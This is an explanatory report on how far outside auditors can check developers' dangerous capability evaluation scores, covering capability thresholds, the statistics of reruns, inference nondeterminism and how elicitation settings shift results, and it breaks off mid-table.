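# What Outside Auditors Can Reproduce of Dangerous Capability Evaluation Scores

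## What a dangerous capability score is and what checking it means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, mostly before release. The result is often a number, such as the share of expert questions the model answered correctly or the share of practice break-ins it completed. The company compares this number with a threshold it set in advance to decide how much protection the model needs. It then publishes a summary in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

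The line is a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar.

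Some of these promises have since loosened. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a move away from hard commitments and toward risk reports and outside review. However, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly state the risk they will accept as thresholds for what a model can do.

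### From a threat scenario to a number

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, an account of how someone could use the model to cause a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this step in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as mapping pathways from models to severe outcomes, and narrowing broad catastrophes down to specific outcomes where a model might help an attacker.

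Suppose a company worries that its new model could help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. In its scenario, a small criminal group without a skilled hacker uses the model to break into a regional hospital's network and lock the computers until the hospital pays. The company's security specialists split the attack into finding a weakly protected machine, getting into it, moving from there to the important machines, and locking them. They judge that amateurs usually fail at the third step, so they build forty practice networks and place a secret string of characters on one protected machine in each. The model can obtain the string only by breaking in. Security people call this kind of exercise capture the flag.

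A language model only produces text, so the company puts it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer in the practice network, returns whatever the computer prints, and stops after 200 commands. The company runs the model ten times on each network, 400 runs in all, and keeps a transcript of each run that records the inputs, the model's output and its actions in full. A short program then grades each run by comparing the string the model submits with the planted one. It marks 96 of the 400 runs as passes, or 24%.

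A score of 24% means very little on its own. The company's policy states its threshold in words, saying that the model must not give substantial help to unskilled people who want to attack poorly defended organisations. Real thresholds look much like this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the published biosafety thresholds as slight variations on a single one, whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. No test measures "significantly enable" directly, and Karnofsky complained in 2024 that such wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation about how to test for it. The company in the example uses a score of 50% on these forty networks as a stand-in for its written threshold.

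The model scores 24%, which is below 50%, so the company states in the system card that the model does not reach the threshold and releases it without the filters and customer checks it had planned for a more capable one. This statement is a rule-out claim, a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability or stays below a threshold. It depends on the score, the choice of networks, the limit of 200 commands, the ten attempts, the grading program and the 50% threshold.

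Some developers compare a new model with an older one instead of with a fixed number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. A developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model it has already evaluated, and draw a conclusion about relative risk. An auditor checking that conclusion would need to examine both models' scores.

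### Why it matters that outsiders can check

The company in the example wants a low score because safeguards cost money, annoy customers and delay the release. It also writes the tasks, builds the scaffold, runs the model and grades the runs. This can bias the score even if nobody cheats, because an engineer who sees 55% will look hard for a flaw in the test but may well not do so after seeing 24%. Karnofsky writes that, as Anthropic prepared for its higher thresholds, its risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures".

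He also explains how he and others expected such policies to work when they devised them in 2023. The commitments did not have to be ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard that it had publicly tied to safety. But this works only if outsiders can tell that the company fell short. If only the developer can say whether the model scored 24% or 55%, the threshold restrains the developer no more than the developer wishes. System cards do not solve this problem, because details of how companies arrived at their results can be scant, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026.

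Checkability is also one reason thresholds refer to capabilities. Other dangerous industries set limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but recommends that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

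Koessler and colleagues argue that estimating the risk from a model requires knowing how many attackers there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society would cope. There is little data from past incidents, so the estimate comes from modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know the model, and governments, which know the attackers. People can test a model's capabilities, however, and the results are "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. A company that must keep its risk estimate under a limit can exploit the uncertainty to "produce the results they desire, with an added veneer of plausibility", and a regulator may have to make its own estimates to detect this. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and base most of the decision on capability tests.

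Others have reached a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as currently easier to measure than quantitative risk assessments, but warns that they may miss how people use a system after release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It has signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

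The claim that capability scores are "easier to evaluate" applies to someone who has the model, and it doesn't show that the scores are also easier to verify without it. The incentive that Koessler and colleagues describe applies to scores as well, because a company can get a low score by not trying very hard to get a high one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators "with access to the same resources" would agree on whether a model has crossed it, but outsiders seldom have the same resources as the company.

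Outside auditors are a small and mixed group, which one advocate of independent verification put at a few dozen organisations worldwide. They include academics and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The non-profit evaluators that NPR describes include METR, SecureBio (which tests models' biology capabilities), Transluce, Redwood Research and Palisade Research. Commercial firms are starting to join them. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's.

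### Four ways to check a score

An outsider checking the 24% could do any of four things, and people tend to call all of them "reproducing" it.

She could **recompute** the score from the developer's own transcripts and grades, without running the model. Suppose she reads the 400 transcripts and finds twelve runs that the grading program counted as failures because the model put the right string inside quotation marks. The corrected score is 108 out of 400, or 27%. Recomputing catches arithmetic and grading mistakes. The transcripts also show how many runs ended only when the model hit the limit of 200 commands, but not what the model would have done with 300.

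She could **rerun** the test with the same tasks and setup on the same model. Her 400 new runs give 101 passes, about 25%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this replication testing. Assessors sometimes repeat an entire suite, but more often they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can expose errors in the original implementation, or a score that jumps when a few words of the prompt change. It requires a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which the Forum says is often hard to achieve. A developer may also refuse to share techniques it regards as secret.

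The European Commission's Code also treats reproducing a result as rerunning the test. It defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", code, computational techniques and test conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on the results. The definition gives no figure for how close two results must be to count as consistent. The Code also does not require anyone to repeat the test. As evidence of reproducibility, a developer may cite a successful reproduction by an independent third party, peer review, public tools and interfaces, or a secure release of its data, code and methods to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

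A score can also be reproducible and wrong. If the scaffold in the example garbles every tenth reply from the practice network, it will do the same for the outsider, and both will get about 25%. The Code allows for this by listing two requirements besides reproducibility: internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting) and external validity (it is a fair proxy for behaviour outside that setting).

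An **independent test** examines the same claim with the outsider's own tasks and setup. Here she builds thirty practice networks, writes a different scaffold, allows 600 commands and makes ten attempts at each network. The model passes 174 of 300 runs, or 58%. She has tested the system card's claim that the model does not give substantial help to unskilled attackers, without trying to reproduce the developer's number.

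Finally, she could do a **method review**, reading the developer's method and evidence without running anything. She would ask whether capture-the-flag exercises measure the ability to attack a hospital or only the ability to solve puzzles, and why the line is 50%. The Frontier Model Forum lists questions of this type, and adds a broader review that traces the reasoning from test results to the decision to release. It also notes that a reviewer who only reads cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. But she could not learn from the other three checks whether 50% was a sensible line.

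### What a higher or a lower score proves

The 58% and the 25% differ greatly in how much they count against the company's claim, for a logical rather than a statistical reason. The rule-out claim is that *S(e)* < *T* for every *e* in *E*, where *E* is the set of setups that the attackers in the scenario could realistically build, *S(e)* is the model's success rate with setup *e*, and *T* is the threshold. A single setup that scores at or above *T* disproves the claim, but one that scores below *T* doesn't prove it, because an untried setup may score higher.

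An outsider who gets 58% under fair conditions refutes the claim. If she gets 25% or 15%, she has failed to refute it but hasn't proved it. For the conditions to be fair, her networks have to be about as hard as the developer's, because a model that scores 24% on hard networks could score 58% on easy ones. She also can't give the model hints that the criminals would lack, and she has to count every attempt, including failed ones. If she had reached 40% on comparable networks, the rule-out claim would survive, but she would have shown that the model could do better than 24% and that the company had a much smaller safety margin than it thought.

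The rerun is therefore a weak check on a rule-out claim, because it only repeats the same setup. The match between 24% and 25% is good evidence that the developer reported its own test honestly, but it provides almost no evidence about setups the developer never tried. A failed attempt to refute a claim supports it only in proportion to the effort behind the attempt, so elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, matters a great deal.

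A low score can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Karnofsky proposes starting from the hardest test that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Evaluators can then design tests that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the hardest test would also pass. A model that fails one of these easier tests would very probably fail the hardest one. In the example, a model that cannot get through a toy network with two machines is unlikely to get through a hospital's. This reasoning weakens as models improve and pass the easier tests.

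By contrast, a claim that a capability is present requires only one setup for which *S(e)* ≥ *T*. A plain rerun is therefore the right check, and an outsider who reproduces the developer's high score confirms the claim. If she gets a low score with her own scaffold, she has not refuted it, because the developer may have built a better scaffold. To undermine the claim, she has to show that the high score is invalid, for instance by finding in the transcripts that the model read the secret strings from a file left accessible. Even then, she has removed the evidence for the capability without showing that the model lacks it.

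All of this concerns what a model can do in a test. It is harder to show either that the model is dangerous in the world or that it isn't. Karnofsky points out that a model might pass even the hardest test without raising real-world risk. In 2024 he advised assuming, at that point, a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and acting on that assumption. Anthropic was soon in a similar position. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised controlled trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation, where the risk can't be shown to be either low or high, the "grey zone". By 2026 he had concluded that a company that paused its development alone, on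 evidence from the grey zone, would mostly look as if it were crying wolf.

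## Random variation in scores: sampling, inference and small test sets

When the auditor reran the ransomware test, she got 101 passes in 400 runs, and the company had got 96. The networks, the scaffold and the model were the same. Neither side made a mistake. Language models behave partly at random, so repeating a test like this one will rarely give the same count. Before she can say whether her score agrees with the company's, she has to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

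### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At low temperatures it mostly picks the most likely one.

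In a long test these small differences grow. If the model guesses a password in one run and scans for open ports in the next, the practice network sends back different replies, the model reacts to them, and by the fiftieth command the two runs may have little in common. Some tasks are so easy or so hard for a model that these differences don't affect the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the noise in a rerun comes from tasks with mixed results.

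### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

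The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The researchers shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

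Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) splits up its sums. When the server is busier, the batch is larger, the rounding comes out slightly differently, and occasionally a different token becomes the most likely. A single user can't see or control how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the GPUs themselves, which do thousands of additions at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab found this explanation incomplete. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got the same answer to the last bit. It also points out that turning a prompt into token probabilities normally involves no step where the finishing order matters.

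The researchers then rewrote the routines so that the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. The new routines are slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same method into SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

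The fix guarantees identical output only on the same hardware and software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version significantly changed the responses. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and a different answer, which can affect the test score.

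An auditor who reaches the model over the internet can't expect to reproduce a transcript word for word, even at temperature zero, unless the company runs a deterministic server and gives her the same hardware and software.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In its example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a 60% question right and always gets a 40% question wrong, so the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances are spread between 1/3 and 1 instead, the average score also rises, from 67% to 75%. If the company and an outside auditor both ran this second test at temperature zero, their scores would match exactly, but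 both would overstate how well the model performs at its normal setting.

### The error on a pass rate

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the evaluator could have used. If each of *n* questions is passed or failed once, and the pass rate is *s*, the standard error is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *s*. With 24% and 400 runs, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the interval goes from about 20% to 28%.

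This calculation is wrong for the company's test, because it assumes 400 unrelated results. The company ran the model ten times on each of forty networks, and if the model broke into a network nine times, it would probably do so on the tenth. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The analyst takes each run's deviation from the average score, adds up the deviations within each group of related runs, squares each group's total, adds the squares, divides by *n*² and takes the square root:

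SE(clustered) = √( (1/*n*²) · Σ over groups ( Σ within group (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) )² )

If the runs in a group are independent, the clustered error is roughly the same as the simple one. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one. On the other two benchmarks it was 1.9 and 1.1 times as large.

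### The same tasks again, or new tasks

The auditor's question decides which error she should use. If she reruns the company's forty networks, only the model's behaviour can vary. With *n* tasks and *K* runs on each, and a true success rate *p*ᵢ on task *i*, the variance of the score is

(1/*n*²) · Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *K*

and its square root is the standard error of a rerun. A task that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to the sum.

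Suppose the model got into six networks on all ten attempts, into nine networks on four attempts out of ten, and never into the other 25, which gives the company's 96 passes. Only the nine networks contribute to the sum, and the standard error of a rerun is 1.2 points. The auditor's five extra passes put her score 1.25 points above the company's, about one standard error. Chance often produces a gap of that size, so her result agrees with the company's.

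If she wants to know how the model would do on other networks of the same type, she has to include the chance variation from which forty networks the company happened to build. The clustered formula does this and gives 5.7 points.

| What could vary | Standard error of the 24% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour, on the same forty networks | 1.2 points | 22% to 26% |
| 400 runs, wrongly treated as unrelated | 2.1 points | 20% to 28% |
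| The model's behaviour and the choice of networks | 5.7 points | 13% to 35% |

The simple formula gives a margin of error that is too large for a rerun and much too small for a general claim about the model. An auditor who used it to check a rerun might miss a real discrepancy, and one who used it to check results on a fresh set of networks might blame the company for a difference caused by chance.

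Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, having the model answer each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and having it answer six times cuts the variance by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so any further gain in precision requires more questions.

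The interval of 13% to 35% may still be too narrow, because it assumes that the company picked its networks at random from some larger pool. In practice, specialists write the dangerous capability tasks they can think of and have time to build. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed most such changes to the new tasks and to noise between runs. It thought the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

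Sampling error matters most when a score is close to the threshold. The company's 24% is more than four standard errors below its 50% line, even using the largest standard error in the table, so chance is very unlikely to explain why the model stayed under it. If the score were 42% on the same networks, chance would be a much more plausible explanation.

### When token probabilities help

For some tests an evaluator can remove the model's randomness without repeating any questions. Suppose a multiple-choice virology question asks for a single letter. If the evaluator can see the token probabilities, she can use the model's probability of picking the right letter, say 0.7, as the score, instead of marking one answer right or wrong. This is the average she would get from an infinite number of attempts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across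 questions, this reduces the variance by two thirds, the most that repeated sampling could achieve.

The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and using token probabilities does not reduce it. Token probabilities are also of little use when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning, and the evaluator would have to average over every chain of thought the model might have written. The same is true of the hacking test, where a pass depends on up to 200 commands and the network's replies to them. Miller recommends simply repeating these tests. An evaluator could force a reasoning model to answer at once and get a precise score, but only for the model without its reasoning.

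Outsiders often can't see the probabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts them as part of grey-box access, which is more than most external evaluators get. Companies have a reason to withhold them, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Request limits may also leave evaluators who have to rely on repeated runs with too few for a statistically significant result.

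### Comparing two scores

Chance also affects relative capability assessments. Suppose a company asks an older and a newer model the same forty biology questions, once each, and the older model gets 18 right (45%) and the newer one 24 (60%). If the company treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 11 points. The 15-point gap is about 1.4 times this, a ratio called *z*. By convention, a gap is significant when *z* is above 1.96, so this one is not. The 95% interval for the difference goes from 7 points in the older model's favour to 37 points in the newer one's.

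But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the analyst takes the difference between the two models on each question and computes the standard error from these differences. This is equivalent to

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·*r* )

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The result depends on facts that the two totals don't contain. If the newer model alone got nine questions right and the older model alone got three, *z* is 1.8, which still falls short. If the newer model got everything the older one did plus six more, *z* is 2.6 and the newer model is very probably better. An outsider who knows only that the scores were 18 and 24 can't tell which of these happened.

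METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, on which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In its January update, METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and ran five models on the same tasks under both. A paired test on the task scores showed that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old software, even though the intervals for o3's time horizon largely overlapped, at 49 to 171 minutes under the old software and 39 to 150 under the new. METR notes that its intervals also reflect the choice of tasks, and so overstate the variation between runs.

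Small tests can detect only large gaps between models. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. With plausible values, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. With the values he uses for tests that involve random answers, forty questions answered once by each model would reliably reveal only gaps of about 30 points or more. Answering each question ten times would lower this to about 17 points.

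### No successes in ten, and three against six

When a model fails all ten attempts at a task, *s* is 0 and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies certainty. A better method is to find which true success rates would make ten straight failures unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

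This makes rule-out claims difficult. Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. These low rates can matter because an attacker may get many attempts. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives a similar figure for high success rates. Estimating the tasks on which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty.

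Counts of this size appear in some of the most important published results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved at another point in the model's development), which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

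The apparent doubling, from three successes in ten attempts to six, may be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.37). The 95% interval is roughly 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six, so the two mostly overlap. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about forty attempts with each checkpoint, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

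AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. Besides these two counts, it had evidence from a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before and which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. That result makes it more plausible that the newer checkpoint is better, but the counts of 3 and 6 alone don't establish this. They also don't establish how the two compare with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and might be as good as either checkpoint.

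The claim that Mythos Preview can complete this range is much better supported. A model would not get through 32 steps of a network attack by luck, so a single valid completion is enough to show the capability. The exact success rate matters only for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

### METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range.

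METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis many times on random resamples of the data. It resamples groups of similar tasks, then tasks within the groups, then runs of each task, so the interval includes the luck of the task selection. For each resample it fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

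Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how fast the curve falls. To estimate *h* well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including some that the model usually fails.

The suite has hardly any tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) reports that no task is longer than 30 hours, so the 55 hours at the top of the interval comes from extending the curve well beyond the longest task. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

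The March analysis also shows how much a few tasks can change a result. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to a little over seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Different reasonable curves also gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, so two analysts with the same transcripts could publish quite different numbers. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

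AISI has the same difficulty with its cyber tasks. Its suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, so the results give almost no information about where the model would start to fail. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased its long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

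### What a developer has to publish

Suppose a second auditor gets 31% where the company got 24%. If she reran the company's forty networks ten times each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. The seven-point gap is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. If she built forty networks of her own, the standard error is about 8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. A larger gap can be informative even when the tasks differ. The first auditor got 58% on her own thirty networks, which is more than three standard errors above 24%, so chance differences between the networks are a poor explanation. Her larger command limit, her scaffold or the difficulty of her tasks are more plausible ones.

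The auditor can make these calculations only if the company publishes more than a percentage. If it adds only the number of tasks and runs, she can tell that the company's rerun error is at most 2.1 points, and she would need a gap of about six points on the same networks before calling it a disagreement. If it also publishes the passes and attempts for each network, a gap of a little over three points is enough. She also needs to know which tasks are related, so that she doesn't count ten variants of one network as ten separate pieces of evidence.

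The company should report the temperature, the limits on each run and the exact version of the model. It should also keep that version available, because independent replication depends on stable access to the same model, as Charnock and colleagues point out. It should say how many runs it discarded or restarted, and why. METR runs each task six times, and often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. A company that restarted only runs with suspiciously high scores would bias the result without changing any individual grade. If the company publishes a confidence interval, it should say whether it resampled runs, tasks or both.

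The company can do all of this without revealing the tasks, by numbering the networks from 1 to 40 and publishing two counts for each. METR already publishes its data and analysis code, although it keeps most of its tasks private. An auditor who reruns the networks could also use the counts to choose which transcripts to check. If the company reports ten passes in ten on network 17 and she gets none, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and she can ask for those twenty transcripts instead of all 800.

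## How prompts, tools and computing budget change a score

The auditor's scaffold and her limit of 600 commands, compared with the company's 200, may explain part of the gap between her score of 58% and the company's 24% for the same model.

Elicitation is largely a search for a better setup. The setup includes the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts), the token budget and the number of attempts. A percentage in a system card is the success rate with one setup, so a poor setup can hide a capability the model has.

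### What the prompt, scaffold, tools and reasoning effort are worth

The prompt includes whatever the model is told after it submits an answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this feedback by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with up to 999 answers allowed per run. In one condition the model got the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer, and in the other it was told whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated answers added 9 points to the score with the neutral acknowledgement and 25 points with feedback on correctness. On a benchmark of command-line tasks the gains were 8 and 12 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback on correctness is realistic in a hacking test, because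 a real attacker can usually tell whether he got in.

OpenAI (2025) tested its small reasoning model o3-mini on 477 tasks that involve fixing real software bugs. The model scored 39% with an open-source scaffold and 61% with an internal one that OpenAI described as representing maximum capability elicitation. An outsider with only the open-source scaffold would have measured a score more than a third lower.

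The evidence on tools is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing different models. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled more than a hundred runs of many models on 290 of these problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. Epoch AI thinks search is probably why, since some of the problems depend on obscure published results.

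Reasoning effort can change a score a little or a lot. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 27% at high, a difference that could easily be chance. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort, so an evaluator can't assume that more effort always raises the score.

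### Token budgets

The best evidence on computing budgets comes from cyber tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. AISI also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so the model can keep working. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

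AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend in this time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

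Other tests show smaller gains or none. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the budget on a software engineering benchmark, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, added 0.3 points. On a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint international testing exercise, reports that a larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, although that model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. By contrast, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that success on Cybench rises with spending. It finds no such pattern on a defensive benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

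Two facts help reconcile these results. The joint exercise compared limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, a single doubling, while AISI's range from 2.5 million to 50 million covers more than four. AISI also reports that extra budget rarely changed results until about November 2025, when models began to make use of it. The joint exercise still gives an auditor reason for caution. If the transcripts in the ransomware example show that most failed runs hit the 200-command limit, the company's 24% might be too low, but she would have to run the model for longer to find out.

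### Many attempts at the same task

An attacker can also simply try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Under best-of-*k* scoring, also called pass@*k*, a task counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

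The formula applies to one task. Putting the average score of a whole test into it gives badly inflated results. With the company's 24% and ten attempts, it predicts 94%. But the model never got into 25 of the forty networks, so it broke into only 15 at least once, or 37.5%. More attempts do nothing for tasks that the model can't do at all. For a whole test, the right calculation is the average over tasks,

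pass@*k* = (1/*n*) · Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

which equals the simple formula only if every task is equally hard for the model, and is otherwise lower.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) raised a small model's score by training it further on hacking tasks. The trained model solved 7.7% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges in one attempt and 9.6% in two, while the simple formula would have predicted 14.8% in two. Epoch AI's data for GPT-5 on FrontierMath also show a smaller gain than the formula predicts, over many more attempts.

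| Attempts per problem | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | Prediction if every problem had a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|
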